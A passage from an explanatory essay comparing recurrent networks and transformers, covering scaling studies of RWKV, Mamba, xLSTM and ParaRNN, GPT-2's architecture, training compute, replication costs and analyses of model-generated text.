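This waiting slowed the training of OpenAI's review model. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever updated its parameters a million times, each time on 128 passages of 256 bytes. The GPUs could process the passages in parallel but had to take the bytes within each passage one at a time, so training involved about 256 million sequential steps. It took a month on four GPUs. A transformer would have processed all 256 positions of a passage at once.

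Each of those steps also uses the chip inefficiently. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU splits a matrix multiplication among many processors, each of which computes a piece of the result. In a recurrent network, every processor needs the other processors' pieces before it can start the next step, so for each token the chip writes the whole hidden state to its slower main memory and reads it back. Developers can keep the processors busier by training on more passages at a time, but memory limits how many.

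This cost comes on top of the efficiency gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured in arithmetic operations.

Recurrence doesn't have to be slow, however. Suppose the hidden state enters the update only through multiplication and addition:

hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the current token but not on the hidden state. Two steps then combine into one:

h₂ = a₂ × (a₁ × h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

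Merging two steps gives a step of the same form, so a computer can merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then combine the results, and so on. A passage of 1,024 tokens takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. This method, called a parallel scan, dates from the 1980s. It doesn't work for an LSTM, because the gates depend on the previous hidden state through nonlinear functions, so two steps can't be merged into one of the same form.

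Researchers were already building recurrent networks along these lines when the transformer appeared. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) names the quasi-recurrent network of 2016 and the simple recurrent unit of 2017 as the closest forerunners of its design. The quasi-recurrent network was a serious competitor on WikiText-103 in early 2018, which supports Christiano's point that other lines of research were open. But it did clearly worse there than a Transformer-XL of the same size, so faster training alone was not enough to match the transformer.

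### Recurrent networks from 2023 onwards

Since 2023, several groups have trained recurrent networks far larger than Branwen thought practical. In *RWKV*, Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) trained six models, from 169 million to 14 billion parameters, on 330 billion tokens. In RWKV, the influence of an earlier token depends on its content and fades exponentially with distance, so the network can keep running totals instead of looking back at every token. The large matrix multiplications don't depend on these totals, so they can run for all tokens at once. Only the totals must be computed sequentially, which takes on the order of d operations per token for vectors of length d, compared with d² for the matrix multiplications.

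RWKV did about as well across twelve language tasks as publicly available transformers of similar size and training compute. Peng and colleagues also trained 45 models to fit a scaling law. As with transformers, the error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute increased, and the line still fitted well when they extended it to ten times as much compute.

Gu and Dao set a harder test by comparing Mamba with a transformer that had the improvements of the intervening years. Mamba's recurrence is linear in the hidden state, but the current token controls what the network keeps. In its simplest form, the update is

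hₜ = (1 − gₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + gₜ × xₜ

where the gate gₜ is calculated from xₜ alone. If gₜ is near 0, the network ignores the token, and if it is near 1, the token replaces what was stored. An LSTM's gates do a similar job, but they also depend on hₜ₋₁, which is what prevents the parallel scan.

This control over memory made a large difference in a test where a network had to copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A linear recurrence with a fixed update got 18.3 percent right, and one with token-dependent updates got 97.0 percent. In ordinary language modelling, Mamba matched the improved transformer at sizes from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Gu and Dao describe it as the first attention-free design to do so.

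The most direct descendant of the LSTM is xLSTM. *xLSTM* (2024) asked how far an LSTM could get with billions of parameters and concluded that it could get at least as far as transformers. The original xLSTM design changed the LSTM's gates and memory.

The strongest evidence comes from *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, published in October 2025, which compares 380 training runs of xLSTM with 292 of a transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 2. Both designs used the same training recipe. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Training compute ranged from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations to 8.5 × 10²², about a quarter of what GPT-3 used.

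At every budget in this range, xLSTM had the lower loss. Its loss also kept falling at a steady rate when the researchers trained small models on far more text than usual, up to 2,200 tokens per parameter. They saw no sign of the levelling off that Branwen expected.

xLSTM's advantage came from cheaper layers. When the researchers picked the best model size for each budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had nearly the same loss. But self-attention takes more arithmetic on long texts, so a given budget paid for a larger xLSTM. Most of the runs used a context of 8,192 tokens, eight times GPT-2's. The advantage grows with context length, so it would probably have been smaller in GPT-2's setting.

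The comparison may also favour xLSTM because of its design and who ran it. The training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, and the transformer followed a 2023 design. The research team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several members work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. Even so, a moderate bias would not make a network that had stopped improving keep pace with transformers over a 30,000-fold range of compute.

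### Why the older LSTM did so much worse

xLSTM can beat a transformer, even though Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM fell further behind with every increase in compute. The two networks have little in common beyond the general idea. Gundlach and colleagues' small LSTMs had a single recurrent layer, while the xLSTMs in the scaling study had many layers, with feed-forward networks between them, and a much larger memory.

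Mishra and colleagues argue that the size of the memory explains most of the older networks' weakness. An LSTM stores its summary as a vector. The version of xLSTM in the scaling study stores a matrix, which it updates in roughly this way:

Hₜ = forgetₜ × Hₜ₋₁ + inputₜ × kₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are a key and a value, much as in a transformer, and multiplying them this way produces a table of numbers. If each has 128 numbers, the memory holds 128 × 128 = 16,384. An ordinary recurrent network with a hidden vector of that length would need 268 million weights just to carry it from one step to the next, and an LSTM would need four such sets. So LSTM researchers could not simply have made the memory bigger.

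At Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested a network closer to the original LSTM in *ParaRNN*. They kept the LSTM's curved functions and found another way to train it in parallel. Their program starts by guessing all the hidden states at once. It replaces the curved functions with straight-line approximations around that guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan, and repeats from the improved guess. Three rounds were enough, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as a simple sequential calculation.

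They trained four networks of about 7 billion parameters:

| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Adapted GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

The adapted LSTM therefore predicted text slightly better than the transformer, but it did worse on some tasks. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the LSTM scored 57.7 percent and the transformer 61.5 percent when each was given five examples.

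To make the calculation practical, Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the LSTM so that each hidden unit depends only on its own previous value and memory cell, not on the other units. Mishra and colleagues object that this takes away much of what a non-linear network can compute. They also point out that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need, so ordinary sequential training could take less computation. The result is therefore good evidence that a recurrent network can work at 7 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about the LSTM as it existed in 2017.

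### Equal loss and unequal recall

Loss is also an incomplete test of whether a recurrent network is as good as a transformer. It is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on recalling an exact detail from far back, such as a name or a phone number. Suppose one token in 500 does, and a recurrent network's loss on those tokens is higher than a transformer's by 5 (in natural-log units). This raises its average loss by only 0.01, or its perplexity by about 1 percent. A small advantage on ordinary words could easily hide that difference.

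We would expect recurrent networks to struggle with recall. A transformer keeps the vectors for every earlier token in its context, while a recurrent network can discard information that later turns out to be needed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in RWKV, and found that its performance depended heavily on the order of the prompt. On one set of tasks, rearranging prompts written for GPT models raised RWKV's score from 44.2 to 74.8 percent.

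Larger memories help but don't remove the problem. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, non-linear networks with vector memories scored about 20 points lower on retrieval than linear networks with matrix memories, which did worse than transformers. Developers often get around this by including a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* did not test recall or any other task, so xLSTM's lower loss in that study doesn't show that it could replace a transformer in every use.

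### How much the newer networks owe to transformers

Branwen could still argue that these networks exist only because transformers came first. RWKV adapts an earlier variant of the transformer. The xLSTM in the scaling study alternates its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does, and Danieli and colleagues built their models by replacing a transformer's attention layers. Branwen made a similar argument in 2021 about another family of networks that had recently done well without attention. He said researchers had arrived at them by starting with a modern transformer and asking how much of it they could remove.

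But some of the borrowed parts are older than the transformer. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in a deep network within a stable range, dates from 2016, and so does the quasi-recurrent network, one of the closest forerunners of Mamba. Someone could have combined them without knowing about transformers, although it is hard to say how soon. Mamba came about seven years after the quasi-recurrent network, but that is a poor estimate of the delay in a world without transformers. More researchers would have worked on recurrent networks, but they would not have had GPT-2 or GPT-3 to convince them that very large training runs were worth the money.

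The later experiments therefore support Branwen's view of the LSTMs of 2017, which were slow to train and had too little memory, but not of recurrent networks in general. The transformer was the first design to make large-scale training worthwhile, but competing designs now scale about as well.

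## How GPT-2 compares with the transformers before and after it

Comparing GPT-2 with other transformers holds the basic architecture constant, unlike a comparison with LSTMs. By February 2019, researchers had been building transformer language models for about a year, so there were several to compare with GPT-2.

### Transformer language models of 2018

Peter Liu and colleagues at Google published one of the first decoder-only transformers in January 2018. They wanted a program to write Wikipedia articles from their cited sources. The 2017 transformer used an encoder to read its input and a decoder to write its output. Liu and colleagues dropped the encoder and joined the sources and the article into one long sequence, so the task became ordinary next-token prediction. They also reduced the computation that attention required, by restricting some layers to nearby text and compressing the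 keys and values in others, so that the model could handle up to 11,000 tokens.

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that OpenAI adopted this decoder-only design for GPT-1. The work this design came from also inspired the GPT-2 team, because a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages.

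In August 2018 Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues, also at Google, trained a 64-layer transformer to predict single characters. Because networks that deep were hard to train, the team also trained the middle layers to predict the next character and the network to predict characters further ahead. The model held the enwik8 record for a few months. But character and byte models still did worse than word models on large datasets, and Radford and colleagues found the same gap when they trained byte models on WebText. They chose a vocabulary of common fragments built from bytes, which can represent any text.

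Baevski and Auli's model of September 2018 applied the transformer to whole words and set a record on WikiText-103, where it had 247 million parameters. Dai and colleagues list a much larger Google transformer from 2018, with 4.9 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-2. It scored a perplexity of 24.0 on One Billion Word, while Baevski and Auli's model scored 24.1 with less than a tenth of the parameters. So GPT-2 was not the largest transformer language model of its time, and a huge parameter count did little to improve a model trained on 800 million words of shuffled news sentences.

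GPT-1 processed text in separate blocks and could not use anything from before the start of the current block. Dai and colleagues' Transformer-XL eased this limit by storing the vectors it computed for the previous block and letting positions in the next block attend to them. It also encodes the distance between two tokens instead of each token's position in its block, because a stored vector's old position number would be misleading in a new block. Each layer extends the network's reach back by one block, so a deep network can draw on text many blocks away.

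Transformer-XL, a 257-million-parameter model trained only on WikiText-103, generated fairly coherent articles thousands of tokens long. A transformer could therefore already write long, fairly coherent passages a month before GPT-2 appeared, although Transformer-XL had learned to write only in the style of Wikipedia.

### What changed between GPT-1 and GPT-2

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 48 |
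| Width (length of each token's vector) | 768 | 1,600 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1,542 million |
| Context | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Vocabulary | about 40,000 | 50,257 |
| Training text | over 7,000 books | over 8 million web pages |
| Tokens per training step | 32,768 | 524,288 |
| Layer normalization | after each sub-block | before each sub-block, and once at the end |
| Initial weights | same spread throughout | smaller in the residual layers |

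Nearly all the extra parameters come from the first two rows. The attention part of a layer holds four square tables of numbers (for queries, keys, values and output), each with width × width entries. The feed-forward network in the same layer is four times as wide inside, which takes as many numbers as eight more such tables. Hence

parameters in the layers ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-1 this gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million parameters. For GPT-2 it gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1,475 million. Most of the remaining parameters are in the table of word vectors.

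Only the normalization and the initial weights count as changes to the architecture, and both are there to make a deep network trainable. Each sub-block of a transformer, whether attention or feed-forward, adds its output f(x) to its input x. GPT-1 applied layer normalization (LN) to the sum, and GPT-2 applied it to the input of f:

GPT-1: x → LN(x + f(x))

GPT-2: x → x + f(LN(x))

In GPT-2's version, x passes up through all 48 layers changed only by addition, so the error signal has a more direct route back to the lowest layers during training. Radford and colleagues compare this to a 2016 image-recognition design.

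The change to the initial weights keeps the numbers near the top of the network from starting out larger as layers are added. If N sub-blocks each add an independent random amount with variance v, the total has variance N × v. Multiplying the initial weights by 1/√N brings the total variance back to v. GPT-2's 48 layers have 96 sub-blocks, so the factor is about 0.1.

Neither change gives the model a new way of using text. A developer with the GPT-1 code could have made both in an afternoon, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that much larger revisions to the transformer have barely altered how it scales. GPT-2 differs from GPT-1 mainly in its size, its training on web pages and the amount of computation used to train it.

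### Does the largest model stand out from the smaller three?

OpenAI trained four sizes of GPT-2 on the same text, which makes it possible to look for a jump between 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. A straight line through the three smaller models, with cross-entropy on one axis and the logarithm of size on the other, predicts what the largest should score. On WikiText-103 the line is

perplexity ≈ 37.0 × (parameters ÷ 117 million)^−0.286

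so each doubling of size cuts perplexity by 18 percent. At 1,542 million parameters it predicts 17.7, and GPT-2 scored 17.5.

| Benchmark | 117M | 345M | 762M | Predicted for 1,542M | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 37.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 32.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 29.4 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
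| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 35.1 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| enwik8 (bits per byte) | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Lower is better in every row. The largest GPT-2 is about 1 percent better than the line on WikiText-103 and worse than the line in every other row, including by 31 percent on LAMBADA. Its accuracy on LAMBADA and on both parts of the Children's Book Test was also below a line through the smaller models. If anything, it did slightly worse than expected for its size.

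A line fitted to only three points is uncertain, and Radford and colleagues tuned each model's learning rate by hand, so small deviations mean little. A scaling law also predicts some flattening when the model grows and the training text doesn't. But if prediction quality had improved suddenly at 1.5 billion parameters, the actual scores would have been well below the predicted ones, and there is no sign of that.

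This comparison can't show a jump that all four models share, such as one from training on WebText. Even the smallest model beat several earlier records. Its size can't explain those results, so WebText and the longer training probably do.

### How much computation GPT-2 used

OpenAI didn't publish GPT-2's training compute, and the available estimates rest on second-hand information. Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model* puts OpenAI's training at 800,000 steps with 512 sequences each, but gives no source. If every sequence had the full 1,024 tokens, that is about 420 billion tokens, and the usual rule gives

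6 × 1.542 billion parameters × 420 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ operations

WebText's 40 gigabytes come to about 10 billion tokens, so the model would have gone through the collection 42 times. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, also gets 42, apparently from the same write-up, and calls the numbers shaky.

The hardware allows a rough check on the training compute. OpenAI is usually said to have used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. Google rated each at 420 trillion operations a second, so together they could have done at most 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Real training runs reach only part of the maximum, and at 30 percent the total would be 2.4 × 10²¹. The week is uncertain. A calculation quoted in sharemywin's forum thread *Ask HN* multiplies 32 devices by 24 hours, 7 days and $8 an hour to get $43,000, with a question mark after the answer.

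A range of 2.4 to 3.9 × 10²¹ is good enough for comparison with other systems:

| System | Date | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's LSTM for product reviews | April 2017 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ensemble of convolutional translation networks | 2017 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Zero (plays Go) | 2017 | over 10²³ |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large (fills in missing words) | October 2018 | at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
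| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 to 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ |

The figures for the LSTM, BERT and the GPT models use the same rule. The GPT-1 figure assumes a dataset of about a billion tokens of books, which OpenAI trained on for 100 passes.

GPT-2 took far less computation to train than the largest earlier AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, two of DeepMind's Go programs had passed 10²³ operations in 2017, at least 25 times GPT-2's total. Among language systems, the translation ensemble had already used a third to a half as much computation as GPT-2, though it divided this among several networks.

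Compared with OpenAI's earlier language models, however, GPT-2 did mark a jump in compute. Compute grew about fourfold in the fourteen months from the review LSTM to GPT-1, then 35- to 55-fold in the eight months to GPT-2. Compute for typical notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, according to the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. At that pace, the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 would have taken two and a half to three years, so GPT-2 came about two years early. GPT-3 followed about fifteen months later with another 80- to 130-fold increase. Among OpenAI's own models, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the two fast points in a row that AI Impacts requires for a new trend.

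Much of GPT-2's training computation produced only small gains. The Weights & Biases author trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 for about an eighth of the supposed 800,000 steps and reached a perplexity of 21 on an imitation of WebText, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model. Yet OpenAI could have kept training, since Radford and colleagues report that all four models were still improving on held-out text when training ended.

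### How soon other groups caught up

The first model to match GPT-2's size and general design, Grover, appeared in May 2019, three and a half months after GPT-2. This short gap suggests that GPT-2 did not depend on a technique that only OpenAI understood. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Grover on news articles to study machine-written disinformation. It had 1.5 billion parameters but covered a narrower range of text, so it matched GPT-2's scale more clearly than its performance.

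The next person to try replicating GPT-2 was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with transformers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) describes spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and training for a week on a free Google machine more powerful than OpenAI's. In a later *Addendum*, he concedes that he had let training and test data mix and had drawn his samples from a half-trained version of the model. His project shows how accessible the hardware had become, but it is little evidence of how close he came to matching GPT-2.

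The better test came from Brown University in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on their own imitation of WebText. They reused Grover's code and most of its settings. They asked OpenAI for missing details and got none, but still reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. GPT-2's lead in prediction therefore lasted at most about six months, and it is very unlikely that its performance depended on anything OpenAI had kept secret.

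Larger models arrived at almost the same time. Nvidia announced Megatron-LM, a GPT-2-style transformer with 8.3 billion parameters, in August 2019. The final version of its paper gives a perplexity of 10.8 on WikiText-103, helped by training on Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data. Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, in September. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and when it published the model in November, GPT-2 was no longer the largest of its kind. Microsoft's Turing-NLG reached 17 billion parameters in February 2020.

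GPT-2 was one of the smaller steps in this sequence by parameter count. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 technical overview, lists BERT-Large at 355 million parameters, GPT-2 at 1.5 billion, Google's T5 at 11 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion. GPT-2 was therefore about four times the size of BERT-Large, while T5 was about seven times the size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 about sixteen times the size of T5.

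A lead of three to six months is short, but it doesn't show how much later the model would have appeared without OpenAI, because Gokaslan and colleagues already knew what to build and that it would work. Still, nothing obvious prevented an earlier GPT-2. The decoder-only design dates from January 2018, and WebText contains no links from after December 2017. It seems nobody had been willing to put a year's worth of ordinary budget growth, and then two years more, into a plain language model.

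### The falling cost of a GPT-2

The supposed week on 32 TPUs would have cost about $43,000 at list prices. Gokaslan and colleagues put their own run at about $50,000 later the same year. Both figures cover a single successful run and exclude salaries and failed attempts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since reproduced GPT-2 several times on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers the 2024 version, and Willison's *nanochat* (2025) covers an early form of the current one. The 2026 results come from the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat*.

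| Date | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculates that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level had fallen 600-fold by January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. The *nanochat* run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 60 to 100 times fewer than GPT-2 did, and better chips and lower prices account for the remaining factor of 6 to 10. Some of the reduction in operations comes from avoiding what now looks like a poor use of compute. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-2 on about 270 tokens per parameter, going through the same pages 42 times, whereas DeepMind's 2022 results favour about 20 tokens per parameter and a model sized to fit. Changing the data also helps. On the *nanochat*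 leaderboard, a switch to a different text dataset alone cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

In a public contest, participants compete to train a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on fixed hardware. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, and the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 4.6 percent per record on average. METR (2026) attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. This progress was fast but came in many small steps, some of which may only help small models.

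METR cites one estimate that training time on fixed hardware has fallen 707-fold since 2019 and another that cost has fallen 75-fold. In both analyses, though, the gain in operations alone is 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

These figures also depend on what counts as matching GPT-2. Karpathy's target is an average over 22 tests. Thomas trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 at home, and several predicted held-out web text better than OpenAI's original. One of the best had a cross-entropy of 3.42, against 3.50 for the original, though the test text came from the same collection as his training text, which favoured his models. After brief training to follow instructions, that copy had an instruction score of 17.5, against 25.7 for OpenAI's model. Doubling the training text lowered the copy's cross-entropy to 3.32 but raised its instruction score only to 18.8. OpenAI's model still had some advantage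 that cross-entropy didn't measure, and Thomas hasn't identified it.

The cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2 fell about 2.2-fold a year between 2019 and July 2024. At that rate, a group with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would have had to wait about three years to train one. Companies that could spend $43,000 on one experiment did not have to wait, and several had spent that much by the end of 2019.

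## Studies of the text the models wrote

Prediction scores can miss differences between models, as Thomas's copies of GPT-2 showed. The readers who called GPT-2 a leap in 2019 were judging the text it wrote.

The ideal test of their impression would be to train a Markov model, an LSTM and a transformer on the same text, draw samples from each in the same way, and show the samples unlabelled to the same readers. Nobody seems to have done this. Researchers have compared samples by eye, counted copied phrases, measured statistical patterns in long texts and collected ratings, but usually for only one or two of the three kinds of model.

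### Samples from Markov models, LSTMs and GPT-2

Shannon's word-pair sample of 1948 made sense for about four words at a time. In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) had later models continue a news sentence that began "Wednesday was the first day at school for". Each model repeatedly added the word it gave the highest probability.

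| Model | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Trigram | the first time in the first time in the … |
| Five-gram | the first time in the history of the world. |
| Simple recurrent network | the first time. |
| LSTM | the school's president, who has been … |
| The newspaper | quadruplets Sarah, Peter, Lucy … |

The trigram model uses only the last two words, so once it writes "in the" a second time, it repeats itself forever. The five-gram model escapes the loop with a stock phrase. Only the LSTM produces anything about a school.

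Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) compared longer samples in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*. They trained a two-layer LSTM and a series of Markov models on eighteen works by Charles Dickens, about 24 million characters. Every model predicted one character at a time, and the Markov models based each prediction on the previous 2 to 12 characters. With four characters, the Markov model still produced made-up words such as "hospite". With twelve, the words were real but sentences became ungrammatical partway through, as in "it served to divert his attention was diverted by any artifice".

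The LSTM could write a whole line of dialogue, such as "'I can refer to the world,' said Mr. Tupman, suspiciously". It opened and closed the quotation marks correctly and gave the speech to a Dickens character, but Mr. Tupman went on to mention a brother who was "on the provoked passage". The LSTM wrote better sentences than the Markov models, though its sentences didn't mean much. However, Lippi and colleagues' strongest Markov model had a memory of only twelve characters, or about two words, which is shorter than that of a word-level five-gram model.

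In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2019) compares GPT-2 with Stu-Bot, a program from the mid-1990s. A colleague at the Santa Fe Institute wrote it to produce fake paper titles in the style of the scientist Stuart Kauffman, using a table of word pairs from Kauffman's writing. Its titles were fairly convincing ("Simulating the Organization of Structures Defies Expectation"), but anything longer turned into nonsense after the first several words.

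Mitchell thought comparing Stu-Bot with GPT-2 was "like comparing a dripping faucet to Niagara Falls". When she gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 the false statement that vaccines cause autism, it continued with a fluent but self-contradictory paragraph of misinformation and two links to real medical papers, neither of which was about vaccines or autism. On another run, GPT-2 wrote that boiling water turns it into iced water.

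The contrast is real, but it covers more than twenty years of progress. Stu-Bot used the simplest possible method and was trained on a few thousand words. Without a sample from a good LSTM of 2016 or 2017, we can't tell how much of the improvement came before the transformer.

### Hand-picked samples and sampling methods

Mitchell had to run GPT-2 several times before it produced a coherent text about vaccines. OpenAI also selected the samples it published when it announced the model, as it acknowledged. Selection can hide large differences in reliability. If a model writes a convincing passage one time in ten, the chance of getting at least one in 25 attempts is

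1 − 0.9²⁵ = 0.93

A model that succeeds half the time would almost certainly produce a successful sample too, so a reader who sees only the best sample from each model can't tell the two apart.

The way a program chooses words from the model's probabilities matters at least as much. One common control is the temperature T, which divides the model's scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

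probability of token j = exp(scoreⱼ / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its highest-scoring options more strongly. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Lippi and colleagues' LSTM kept repeating "I had no sooner said that" at a temperature of 0.1, and at 2 it wrote strings like "brassbling, on what cohn". By most of their measures, its text was closest to Dickens at temperatures between about 0.8 and 1.

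OpenAI used top-k sampling for GPT-2. At each step, the program keeps the k most probable tokens (OpenAI used 40), rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws the next token from them. This excludes the many unlikely tokens, any one of which can derail a paragraph. Beam search instead tracks several candidate texts and looks for the most probable text overall, but it works badly for open-ended writing. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, 2023) reproduces a well-known example that starts from OpenAI's prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the continuation soon gets stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university.

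If someone compares a 2015 LSTM sample drawn from the full vocabulary with a GPT-2 sample drawn from the 40 most likely words at each step, part of the difference may be due to the sampling method. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

### GPT-2 against an earlier story generator

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), by See, Pappu and colleagues, dealt with this problem by comparing two models under top-k sampling at many values of k. One was the smallest GPT-2, trained further on stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. The other was the leading story generator of 2018, the Fusion Model, a convolutional network with some self-attention. The Fusion Model had more than twice as many parameters, but GPT-2 had trained on 45 times as much text.

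| | Fusion Model | Smallest GPT-2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word | 37.5 | 31.5 | |
| Finds the right prompt for a story among ten | 39.8% | 80.2% | 10% |
| Fails to prefer the original sentence order | 3.4% | 2.2% | 93.3% |

For the second row, See and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to each of 1,000 human-written stories after its true prompt and after nine others. For the third row, they made 14 altered versions of each story by swapping neighbouring sentences, and counted an error if the model gave any of them a higher probability than the original.

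GPT-2 was twice as good at linking stories to prompts, even though its perplexity was only 16 percent lower. One possible reason is that small advantages accumulate over a long text. If the right prompt makes each word of a 500-word story just 1 percent more probable, it makes the whole story about 145 times more probable. A model whose predictions improve slightly but consistently with the right prompt will therefore pass this test nearly every time, while a model whose predictions don't improve will do no better than chance.

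See and colleagues suspected that the transformer's stronger self-attention was responsible. Their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra training text. It also didn't include a recurrent network or an n-gram model.

The two models differed little in how much they repeated themselves. See and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different words in a story by the total number of words. People's stories scored 60 percent, and the Fusion Model at k = 10 scored 42.4 percent. GPT-2 scored very slightly higher than the Fusion Model at most values of k. When the models sampled from the whole vocabulary, both matched the human figure, but their stories lacked common sense and didn't hold together from one sentence to the next. Repetition in these stories therefore came mainly from the sampling method, and GPT-2's much larger training set did little to reduce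 it.

All these measures are automatic. See and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the stories, and noted that only human evaluation can reliably assess overall quality. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), which introduced the Fusion Model, reports that human judges matched stories to prompts 7 percent more accurately when the generator included the fusion mechanism. GPT-2's gain on the automatic version of the task was much larger, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

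### How much the models copied

Fluent text is less impressive if the model has memorised it. A trigram model without smoothing is an extreme case, because it can only write three-word sequences that appear in its training text. It can still combine these into new ten-word sequences, so long new sequences alone don't show that a model is sophisticated.

Lippi and colleagues measured the longest string of characters that each model's output shared with the novels it had trained on.

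| Text | Longest copied string (characters) |
|---|---|
| Markov model, 2 characters of context | 19 |
| Markov model, 10 characters | 73 |
| Markov model, 12 characters | 125 |
| LSTM, temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2 | 40 to 60 |
| *Oliver Twist*, compared with five other Dickens novels | 45 |

The Markov models improved mainly by copying more. The LSTM wrote better sentences and copied about as much as Dickens repeated himself. The comparison with Dickens is rough, because the length of the longest match depends on how much text is compared. Still, the LSTM's improvement clearly did not come mainly from copying more, and the LSTM achieved it without the transformer architecture.

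*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of LSTMs and transformers on this question. The researchers trained an LSTM, a transformer and Transformer-XL, which carries information over from earlier blocks of text, on WikiText-103. Each model wrote 1,000-word continuations of 1,000 prompts, each 512 words long, using top-k sampling with k = 40. The researchers compared these continuations with the text a person had written after each prompt.

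| | New two-word sequences | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 6% | 31% |
| The three models | 2 to 3% | 17 to 22% |

The LSTM was the least original on short sequences and the transformer the most, with Transformer-XL in between. McCoy and colleagues suggest that recurrence makes a network rely heavily on the last few words, so it tends to memorise common pairs and triples. Most sequences of five or more words were new for every model, and beyond six words the models were more original than the human text. In Transformer-XL's output, 74 percent of sentences also had an overall grammatical structure that matched no sentence in the training data.

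All the models occasionally copied passages of 100 words or more. McCoy and colleagues think this happens when a passage occurs many times in the training text. WikiText-103 has 159 articles on different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition between Oxford and Cambridge, and they share many sentences. One 100-word passage that all three models produced appears there 56 times.

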